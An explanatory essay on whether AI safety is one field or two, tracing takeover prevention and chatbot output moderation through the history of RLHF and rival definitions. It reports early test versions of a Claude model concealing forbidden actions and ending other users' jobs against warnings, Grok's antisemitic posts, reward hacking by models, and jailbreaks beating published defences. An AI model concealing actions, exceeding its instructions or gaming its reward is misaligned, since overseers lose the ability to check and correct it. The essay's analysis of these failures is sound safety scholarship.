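# Is AI safety one field or two? Takeover, output moderation and the competing definitions

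## What are the two kinds of AI safety?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People use the phrase for two activities that look quite different. Some mean takeover prevention, which is work meant to stop AI systems from escaping human control and gaining power over people. Others mean output moderation, which uses training, filters or usage rules to control what a model (the trained program underneath a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude) may say or produce. The two-way split is the claim that AI safety consists of these two distinct activities. Not everyone accepts it, and the disagreement affects who does the work, what companies test before a release and what a law on "AI safety" would regulate.

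A single assistant could fail in both ways. Suppose a company runs one on a social network and also uses it as an agent, which carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. The assistant might post abuse about an ethnic group and then, during a programming job, break one of its operators' rules and hide what it did. Both kinds of failure have happened, though in different products.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). The company apologised within days. It said an update had left Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including those with extremist views, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

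The case of concealment comes from the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's published test report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of the model did things they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to cover them up. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking shortcuts on tasks users had given it, with no hidden goal, and found no clear case in the final version.

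Anyone who read Grok's posts could see what was wrong with them, and a filter that caught the offensive words would have prevented most of the damage. An agent that conceals its actions may write nothing offensive, but the people in charge can no longer check and correct it. Although this did little harm in these tests, Anthropic warns that its present methods could easily prove inadequate to prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems.

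Both of these can sensibly be called safety failures. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, researchers who feared a hostile superintelligence were the first to use the phrase "AI safety". For them, a safe machine is one that stays under control however powerful it gets. Companies that sell chatbots use the word more in the sense of product safety, meaning that a chatbot doesn't injure its users or help them injure anyone else. The "safety evaluations" in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) test whether Claude follows the company's usage policy on subjects like child exploitation and self-harm. But an early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dealt with the most extreme risks, counted misinformation, bias and toxicity among "other areas of AI safety", so the same company has used the word in both senses.

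Politicians and businessmen have stretched the term "AI safety" further. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety matters. Axios describes Musk as leading an opposing effort to make the term mean removing guardrails against offensive speech, on the grounds that nobody should teach an AI to say untrue things for political reasons.

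### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *Misalignment* means that a system acts on goals or dispositions its developers did not intend. For instance, during the Mythos Preview tests, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job on a server. The model ended all the similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

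The definition leaves open whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor who spoke to PolitiFact about Grok, went further and said that every model is "aligned" to some set of ideals. A second ambiguity matters more here. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who works on existential risk, distinguishes getting a model to do what people want from getting it to *want* to do what people want. A chatbot that reliably declines to write slurs is aligned in the first sense, but whether it is aligned in the second depends on how it would behave unobserved, which is the concern in discussions of takeover.

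*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a scammer uses one to fake the voice of a victim's relative. Making a system obey its users doesn't prevent misuse, because the system may be doing exactly what its user wants. Much of output moderation aims to prevent misuse, though a chatbot can also give a dangerous answer to someone who meant no harm.

*AI ethics* is the research tradition concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI. A typical subject is lending software that rejects people because of their skin colour. *Trust and safety* is a profession that developed at internet platforms and handles abuse and harmful content, for example by removing deepfake pornography and closing fraudsters' accounts. *AI security* means protecting AI systems from attack. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions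 in a web page so that an agent reading the page obeys them instead of its user. Governments also use "AI security" for the study of AI's threats to national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for Stanford's course on trust and safety, interprets the change as a shift towards national security.

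A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. OpenAI's framework for extreme risks, as Stamos summarises it, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in economic damage. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A terrorist who spread a known disease with a chatbot's help might cause a catastrophe that the world recovered from. An AI system that took lasting control of every government would be an existential disaster even if nobody died.

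### How developers make a chatbot safe

Stamos describes a pipeline of five steps and says that every major laboratory follows some variant of it.

Output moderation starts with a written policy. Anthropic has a usage policy on what people may do with Claude, and invites outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and mental health to probe the policy's weak points with difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used this kind of testing to find when Claude might give outdated information, then added a banner that pointed voters to an authoritative source. Anthropic also has a document on how the model itself should behave, which it calls a constitution. OpenAI calls its version a Model Spec.

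The next step is training. After its first round of training, a model only predicts text. If it is given racist invective, it may well continue in the same vein. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in a lecture quoted on the web page *safety* that this is in some sense what its makers designed it to do. Developers change this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. Anthropic has an AI evaluator do much of the comparing, with the constitution as its standard. One result of fine-tuning is refusal, when a model declines a request it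 has learned to treat as harmful. But refusing everything would be a poor outcome. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic worked with a crisis-support organisation so that Claude would respond with some care instead of shutting the conversation down.

The developer then tests the model with both harmful and harmless requests, since a chatbot that refuses too much has also failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports mixed results. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Results improved with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic also tests for catastrophic misuse, and judged that this model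 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

That judgement explains the fourth step, filters. These are usually separate models, called classifiers, that read the conversation in real time and can block an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters. When Fable's filters block a request, such as one about writing software exploits, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Filters make crude mistakes. In June 2026, asking an earlier version "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Help Net Security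 reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust.

Last, Anthropic monitors use after release. Some abuse can't be seen in any one conversation, such as an automated propaganda campaign, which may consist of hundreds of innocent-looking requests. The company therefore has software summarise conversations and then looks for patterns across an account. It uses what it finds to update its policies, training and filters.

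None of this is foolproof. Stamos cites a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

Developers built much of this apparatus for output moderation, but it has other uses too. The training that teaches a model to refuse also shapes how it treats its operators' rules. Automated monitoring helped Anthropic find the cover-ups in Mythos Preview, which a filter for dangerous biology would have missed.

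### Three other splits

People often run the two-way split together with three other distinctions, and each of these draws its line somewhere else.

The most familiar division is between two groups of researchers, those in AI safety and those in AI ethics. Aaronson, in the lecture quoted in *safety*, calls AI ethics and AI alignment "two communities that despise each other", though he admits this is a radical oversimplification. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives a more careful account, in which safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to a social system whose old inequities the software encodes and scales up. AI ethics also covers harms that involve neither output moderation nor takeover. The biased lending software is a central case for the field, yet it may contain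 no offensive sentence for a moderator to remove, and it has nothing to do with takeover.

The distinction between long-term and near-term safety sorts concerns by when they are expected to arise. Stamos puts the alignment community's concerns 4 to 25 years away and describes those of trust and safety as immediate. This matches the division into two kinds of AI safety only while takeover prevention has nothing to study yet. The concealment in Mythos Preview happened in 2026, in a model that staff were already using. A takeover may be years away or may never happen, but some of the behaviour that would make one possible has already been recorded.

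The distinction between safety and security depends on whether there is an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and places it in non-adversarial settings. By this definition, a chatbot that gives out instructions for a poison has a security failure if a user tricked it with a jailbreak, and a safety failure if it volunteered them to a curious student. Dividing AI safety into takeover and output moderation puts both cases under output moderation, and the same filter might stop both. The distinction between safety and security is also unsettled, because Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code.

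### The rival hypotheses

On one view, takeover prevention and output moderation are distinct categories that share a name. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* argues similarly that people who guard against nuclear disaster or bioweapons should not also be responsible for ethnic diversity in image generators, just as a workplace-safety agency should not have to cut carbon emissions. But that argument is about who should do the work, and people can do different jobs within one field, as surgeons and anaesthetists do. Semafor's division also doesn't exactly match the one between takeover prevention and output moderation, since keeping bioweapon recipes out of a chatbot's answers is output moderation, and Semafor groups it with preventing catastrophe.

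The other view is that AI safety is one field whose definition is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simplest version of this view, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Bias, misinformation and loss of control then all belong to the same field.

Evidence could help decide between these views. If the categories are distinct, most real incidents should fall clearly into one or the other, and a developer should be able to stop a model from using foul language without changing how honest it is with its operators. If there is one field, training that alters one kind of behaviour should often alter the other, and the same methods should work for both. Who publishes with whom and how companies and governments divide the work are also relevant, but they are weaker evidence, because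 people also form groups out of habit or because of who pays them. The evidence in the September system card is mixed. Anthropic reports "Safeguards and harmlessness" and "Alignment assessment" in separate chapters, as one would expect if the categories are distinct, but the alignment chapter also measures how readily the model cooperates with misuse.

People also argue over what "AI safety" should mean, which suggests one contested idea more than two unrelated meanings that share a name. Semafor wants the term kept narrow, and Musk wants its meaning reversed. Nobody argues over whether "bank" really means a lender or the side of a river. This evidence is weak, because people could also be fighting over the label itself, which attracts money and political attention.

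Both views may be wrong about how many kinds of AI safety there are. Some harms involve neither a takeover nor offensive output, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or automation eliminating millions of jobs. Stamos counts four kinds of safety problem, partly to include cases like these. If such cases are common, takeover prevention and output moderation don't cover all of AI safety, however different they are from each other.

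## How did one phrase come to cover takeover and chatbot output?

The fear of a takeover came first, and for years it had no settled name. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote about "friendly AI", meaning a machine that would be far more intelligent than people but still want what was good for them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists the research problems of that period: how to give such machines human values, keep them under control and prevent catastrophic unintended consequences. The list does not include chatbots saying rude or dangerous things.

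*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), an article by Yampolskiy and Fox in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, introduced the language of engineering. Yampolskiy and Fox called for a new science of safety engineering for building machines that maximise what humans value. They thought it misguided to limit an AI's harmful effects by constraining its behaviour. A filter on a chatbot's answers is such a constraint, so they would probably not have accepted much of today's output moderation as a solution to their problem.

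Some early proposals did deal with a machine's output. In 1986 Eric Drexler suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could study what they produced and use it safely. But the confinement was meant to protect people from the machines themselves, not from rude or offensive output.

By 2014 the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it still wrote about safety in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI (2014) describes an AGI as a machine that could achieve its goals consistently in a very wide range of situations, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue could do so only in chess.

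### "AI safety" becomes a broader term

Around 2015 these researchers adopted the phrase "AI safety". David Krueger, who has long worked on existential risk and was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, sees this as an effort to make the study of existential risk respectable by widening it to include uncontroversial problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing (*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*). He recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that many AI researchers then thought it silly to talk about machines having goals of their own.

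His example of the broader usage is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. It describes five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Each problem has a mundane version that an engineer could work on immediately, and a version that would matter a great deal if the machine were very powerful.

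- *Negative side effects.* If a robot's only reward is for moving a box, it will knock over a vase that stands in the way, because nothing in its objective gives the vase any value. Nobody can list every vase in advance. A much more capable system with the same indifference could do far more damage on the way to its goal.
- *Reward hacking.* A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might switch off its own cameras, or hide from people who could tell it about new messes. In a more powerful system, this would amount to deceiving the people in charge.
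- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask somebody about every object. People will have the same difficulty supervising an AI system whose work is too extensive or too complicated for them to check.
- *Safe exploration.* A robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Some mistakes are irreversible, and a takeover would be one of them.
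- *Distributional shift.* A robot that learned its job in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet. Similarly, a system that behaved well in testing might behave badly once it had real power.

Amodei and colleagues mostly left the extreme versions unstated, but one remedy they suggested for side effects comes close to takeover prevention. They considered penalising a robot for gaining influence over its surroundings, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it didn't plan to spill any. They thought the penalty might be based on empowerment, the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions can carry about its possible future states. An agent locked in a room has little empowerment, but getting a key would increase it.

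The measure is flawed because it counts control over a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses as one bit, the same as control over a desk lamp, since each has only two settings. The penalty could even lead a robot to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

There is fairly good evidence for Krueger's reading of the paper. Amodei and colleagues wrote that one need not bring up superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so can make the discussion needlessly speculative. They placed MIRI in a "futurist community" and contrasted its philosophical work with their own experiments. Yet the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, had paid for part of co-author Paul Christiano's work. But a wish for respectability may not have been the main motive. Amodei and colleagues said that practical research would probably help with both short-term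 and long-term risks, and they may have believed it.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives nearly the opposite history, in which engineers had spent decades making AI systems robust and reliable before recent discussion narrowed "AI safety" to existential risk and overshadowed their work. Amodei and colleagues themselves mention earlier safety research, including a mathematical verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system. The two histories are compatible because the work is older than the name. Engineers had long made machines safe, but the people who made "AI safety" the name of a field were mostly worried about superintelligence.

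The broader definition still left out privacy, fairness, security and abuse, which Amodei and colleagues listed as related problems, each with its own literature. They mentioned offensive language in only one example, under distributional shift, where a language model produces offensive text with high confidence and fails to detect the problem. They thought systems that only give recommendations to human users usually had relatively limited potential to cause harm, and were more concerned about machines with direct control over things like industrial processes.

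Not everyone adopted the broader meaning. Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still defined AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of AGI, while citing *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper. Others distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety. According to Krueger, this grouped AI ethics with crash prevention, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other.

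### Chatbots become the test case

Moderating chatbots became part of alignment research through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Several of the five problems arise because it is hard to write down an objective that captures what people want. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Amodei and others used people's comparisons instead of a written objective to train systems that played video games and controlled simulated robots. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labour, which would cost only about $36 at the American minimum wage.

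Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues next applied the method to language, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They argued that this mattered for safety because people often express complicated values in words, so a system has to learn those values through language. The OpenAI team, which again included Christiano and Amodei, trained models to continue a text in a cheerful tone and to summarise articles. Human judges rated the summaries very highly, but the models mostly copied whole sentences. The team suspected that the models were exploiting the judges' reliance on simple rules of thumb, which would be a small case of reward hacking. In another run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as negative as possible.

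GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the method a commercial use. The model could translate or answer questions, but only if the user wrote the task as a text for it to continue, such as a list of fruit names in English and French with the last French name missing. Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that alignment techniques turned the model into a product anyone could use. Problems that AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense very quickly became central to their field.

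Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who worked at Anthropic with Amodei and Olah, then made the language assistant the test case for alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They argued that anyone who can work on a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Alignment researchers had once had an excuse, because no general-purpose, highly capable AI was available to study, but now they could study large language models.

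An obvious objection was that aligning a superintelligence might be a different kind of problem from aligning a chatbot. Askell and colleagues said they shared this concern, but argued that the best starting point was still an aligned system at the current level of ability, which researchers could then try to break and scale up. If researchers kept failing to align even current systems, they would learn where the difficulties lay and have a strong argument for more caution in building larger models. Research on chatbots was therefore meant to help prevent takeover even if it failed.

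"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Its practical description of "harmless" is narrower than its theoretical one. An appendix defines alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way, and a harmless assistant as one that always tries to avoid harming the people it serves, which would cover a takeover. In the working description, a text-based assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and should take care when giving sensitive advice. Almost all of this concerns what the assistant writes, which is reasonable because such an assistant can only produce text.

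The paper's appendix also considers a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to human feedback and follows instructions as people intended. This is close to what theorists of takeover call corrigibility. The appendix describes the word as a good candidate because a separate term would draw attention to failures of that kind, but the list stayed at three. It also warns that the three criteria were not chosen to contain an imperfectly aligned AI, and that doing so might take additional work. Companies and other researchers adopted the three words much more readily than the fourth word or the warning.

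*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) turned the definition into training data. Crowdworkers talked to a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that the model could learn to avoid it. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as harmful. Because these workers were trying to provoke a chatbot, they may well have come to understand harm as something a chatbot says.

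The results explain much of the method's later success. Models trained on both sets of data were far less harmful than models trained only to be helpful, and were still very useful. The two aims did conflict, because a reward model trained mainly to recognise helpful replies did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, presumably because the most helpful answer to a request for help with a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Training on a mixture of the data solved most of this problem. Small models did somewhat worse on standard tests after the training, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) generally did better. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without such training, and a company with no interest in superintelligence could agree for purely commercial reasons.

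It could also have adopted the method without the harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions but did not train it to be harmless. People could use the technique to increase or decrease whatever behavior they chose, and Bai and colleagues called it a legitimate concern that others might use such techniques for censorship or misinformation.

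They did not present their assistant as a solution to the original problem either. They called their earlier paper "step zero" and this one step one. They had studied the model's average behaviour, not its worst-case behaviour, and they worried that their training might align models only "on the surface". Human feedback is also limited because people cannot penalise errors that are too subtle for them to notice. These limits matter for takeover, where the danger comes from a system that looks well-behaved to its overseers.

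Later work made the training easier to automate. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human judgements for helpfulness but used an AI system's judgements for harmlessness. By 2024 the criterion had shrunk to a short prompt. The experiments in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) include an AI judge that decides whether a reply is harmful. The judge must consider whether the reply is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without due care, and then answer yes or no. These are the points of the 2021 description in nearly the same words. The prompt omits Askell and colleagues' remarks that harm depends on culture and context, and that an aligned baseline was only the first stage of a larger project.

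Takeover prevention and output moderation share a name for historical reasons. Some of the same people worked on both. They taught chatbots what not to say using a method they had developed with future systems in mind, and they called the work alignment research throughout. This shared history does not make the two the same problem, any more than a shared use of statistics makes medicine and insurance one field.

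### Fairness research and platform moderation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people began to see what language models wrote. Axios describes the guardrails of this period as patches that companies added because retraining their models would have taken too much time and money. That description fits filters better than harmlessness training, which Bai and colleagues had described seven months before ChatGPT's release. Alignment research was only one source of output moderation. Two other groups had worked on related problems for years without calling them AI safety.

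One group was fairness researchers, who already had their own literature when *Concrete Problems* listed fairness as a separate subject. Their concerns entered alignment research through the word "discriminatory" in the definition of harmlessness, so Bai and colleagues tested their models for bias. The results were discouraging. Training made the models speak more positively about every racial and religious group, but their gender biases still closely tracked those of the underlying model.

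The other group worked in trust and safety, and its influence on chatbots was more direct. When Anthropic explained the principles behind Claude in May 2023, it named trust and safety best practices as one source, alongside the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and rules that other AI laboratories had proposed. A survey of the field, *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024), lists moderation as a topic in AI safety. The tools it covers include Perspective API, which Google first offered to publishers for detecting abusive comments written by human readers. The exchange between the two professions continues in the Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, in which someone who spent four years judging Facebook's and Instagram's decisions applies that experience to an AI company's rules for its model.

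Moderating a chatbot resembles moderating social media, but the comparison is imperfect. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of public opinion in Germany and the United States, cites Askell and colleagues among the works that justify altering a model's output to prevent harm, and suggests the moderation of online platforms as a possible parallel. It adds that people may judge the moderation of a machine differently, since no person wrote the text. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse is deciding how its own product behaves, not silencing somebody as a platform does when it deletes a post.

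Within a few years, some specialists were using "safety" to mean moderation alone. *AEGIS* (2024), which presents a system for classifying harmful prompts and answers, uses the word "to indicate content safety". It also calls safety "a nascent concept" for language models. "Nascent" was a fair description from the perspective of trust and safety, but it must have seemed odd to anyone who had been worrying about superintelligence since the 2000s.

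The new arrangement also caused resentment. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Researchers working on AI's present harms replied that the letter focused too much on speculative risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write that this exchange made the tension between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" more widely known.

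Journalists began to ask about a schism. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the AI industry, answered in July 2023 with an essay titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. She objected that the word suggests a single group that broke apart, and that there had never been one. Earlier papers support her on this point. *Concrete Problems* treated fairness as other people's work in 2016. In 2022, Bai and colleagues noted that others had already discussed the ethical problems of language models at length, and cited Bender's research as an example. After ChatGPT, people from these separate traditions were working on the same product, and many of them used the same word for their work.

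Her objection is about where the researchers came from, though, and doesn't settle whether their problems are distinct. Harmlessness training grew out of the research tradition concerned with takeover, not AI ethics, so the division between takeover prevention and output moderation is partly a division within that tradition.

### New names for the old worry

As the term "AI safety" spread, people who cared mainly about takeover kept looking for a more exact one. The first was "alignment", which they introduced for the hard technical problem of making an AI so faithful to one's values that one could safely hand things over to it. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger still described "AI alignment" as the more specific term for work on existential risk.

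The term "alignment" did not stay specific, because the researchers who trained chatbots were using it too. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano worried that companies would use alignment techniques to produce extremely cautious and inoffensive systems. People who found these systems annoying, he feared, would come to think of alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive". Stephen Casper, who also works on AI safety, quoted this warning and agreed with it, but denied that existential safety was separate from work on present systems. By the time Krueger wrote his essays, a colleague could describe his own work to him as "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that five years earlier the same man might have said the reverse.

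OpenAI tried adding a prefix to "alignment" when it named its "superalignment" team, whose job was to limit harm from advanced AI. The name reflected a fear that existing techniques would stop working on systems more intelligent than their makers. The head of the team left amid publicity in 2024.

"Existential safety" was a more deliberate correction. Krueger says that people popularised it to fight the dilution of "AI safety", a dilution that had seemed useful in 2015. He saw the need for the new term at Britain's institute, where his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. In a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger argued that companies have too little incentive to invest in safety, and had to specify that he meant reducing the risk of human extinction.

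The most recent substitute for "AI safety" is "AI security". Krueger connects it with political attacks on AI safety as "woke", which led some organisations to rebrand. Britain's institute is the best-known body to have adopted the new term. Computer security specialists already used "security" for their own subject, which Amodei and colleagues had distinguished from accidents in 2016.

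## Which definitions of AI safety compete?

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three definitions that people in the field state or seem to follow, and argue that everyone should adopt the broadest. They think the choice matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, who works with whom and which experts politicians consult.

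### Three conceptions

Under the *Safety Conception*, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development or deployment of AI systems. The harm can be of any kind or size, so the definition covers work on biased hiring software, leaks of private data and a hostile superintelligence. Because it includes harms from development, it also covers environmental harm from training a model and harm to the workers who process the data. The research can use any method, from philosophy to drafting a proposal for a licensing law. Research with another purpose, such as finding new forms of political representation, falls outside the definition.

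Harding and Kirk-Giannini find something like this in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, in a definition by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in the US AI Safety Institute's description of its purpose and on Wikipedia. The first two are poor examples. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents and set aside fairness, privacy and abuse. The Center's definition also concerns unintended behaviour, so it leaves out the criminal use of a chatbot that works as designed.

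On the *Catastrophic Conception*, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future AI systems. MIRI has long written about the field this way. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, does too, and gives the danger from powerful misaligned AIs as its main reason for existing. People can slip into this definition from a broader one. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog post, first describes AI safety as ensuring that no harm comes from training or deploying a model, then immediately narrows the subject to technical means of preventing large-scale harm.

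This conception excludes most research on bias, misinformation and privacy. It is still wider than takeover prevention, because a terrorist could use a chatbot to cause a catastrophe while the AI remained under perfect control. The word "future" is also outdated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by Casper and Mindermann (2026) with more than 100 contributors, warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. Several developers say that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of such misuse.

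The *Engineering Conception* treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep things like aircraft and power stations from hurting anyone. It defines the field by its methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how an engineer identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and estimates the risk of each by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. The engineer then controls and monitors those risks, sets an acceptable level and writes an argument that the system meets it. Testing a model against unfamiliar or hostile inputs fits this description well, but it doesn't cover philosophical arguments about whether a superintelligence would seek power or proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them.

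Perhaps few people hold this view in its strict form. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it suggested in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, but admit that other writers only want AI researchers to learn from safety engineers. The Singapore agenda comes fairly close to the strict view in practice. Casper and Mindermann organise its chapter on development around the engineer's sequence of specifying, building and verifying a system, and they leave out policy research. But they present this as the scope of one report rather than of the whole field. They also leave out self-driving cars, which are among the AI systems safety engineers know best.

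The differences show up when one applies the definitions to particular research projects.

| Research project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a driverless car in fog | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Arguing that a superintelligence would seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Training a chatbot not to write slurs | Included | Only as practice for controlling later systems | Only if it uses safety engineering's methods |
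| Designing a licence for developers of very large models | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Asking who has the right to let software decide benefit claims | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

### The argument for the broadest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger between the *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, and the *operative* concept, which determines how they apply the word. An organiser might say that AI safety covers every harm from AI, then turn down a paper on hiring software for an AI safety workshop because it "isn't really safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that in much of the field, the manifest concept is close to the Safety Conception, but the operative concept is often narrower.

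Their evidence is mostly definitions and mission statements. These are good evidence of how people describe the field, but weaker evidence of the operative concept, which is about how people run the field.

They then ask which concept of AI safety people ought to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want one that explains what unites the field's typical research programmes and helps to reduce the harms that AI causes.

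Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception best serves the explanatory purpose. Philosophical work on whether machines would seek power has little obviously in common with software that detects unusual inputs, but on the Safety Conception they belong together because both aim to prevent harm. On their account, the Catastrophic Conception does worse because much of the field's central work, such as fine-tuning with human feedback, concerns present models and has no special connection with catastrophe. It also obscures causes that different harms share, such as the training text that leads language models to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. The Engineering Conception fails because it excludes the philosophical work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini generalise from these two failures that any narrower definition would miss such connections, while any broader one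 would include research unrelated to harm and leave nothing to hold the field together.

A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can fairly reply that research on present models can itself aim to prevent future catastrophes. Askell and colleagues justified their work on a chatbot in much this way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this justification also has to assume that lessons from present models will carry over to later ones. By the defender's reasoning, if two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that wrote about future systems would be doing AI safety. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition also depends on aims. If two teams make the same image classifier more reliable, one to prevent accidents and the other to increase sales, only the first is doing AI safety research by that definition.

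Their example of hate speech and bomb instructions is also weaker than it seems. A model writes both, and this common cause helps to unify output moderation but doesn't connect it to takeover. Their example of an AI-assisted collapse of democracy supports a broader connection, because such a collapse would be a larger version of harms that misinformation researchers already study.

For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. Members of the first choose projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The second works the same way but considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. The first should prevent more harm, because the other two rule out some useful projects from the start. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that technical work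 is much easier to do and check on existing systems. They also worry that a company could use a narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

This comparison unfairly favors the broad definition. The first community does well because its members choose projects on their merits, and adopting a broad definition doesn't make anybody do that. Public health covers both colds and pandemics, but that doesn't determine how a ministry should divide its budget. A broad field might drift towards whatever is easiest to measure, and the remark about existing systems suggests that this would favor work on present harms.

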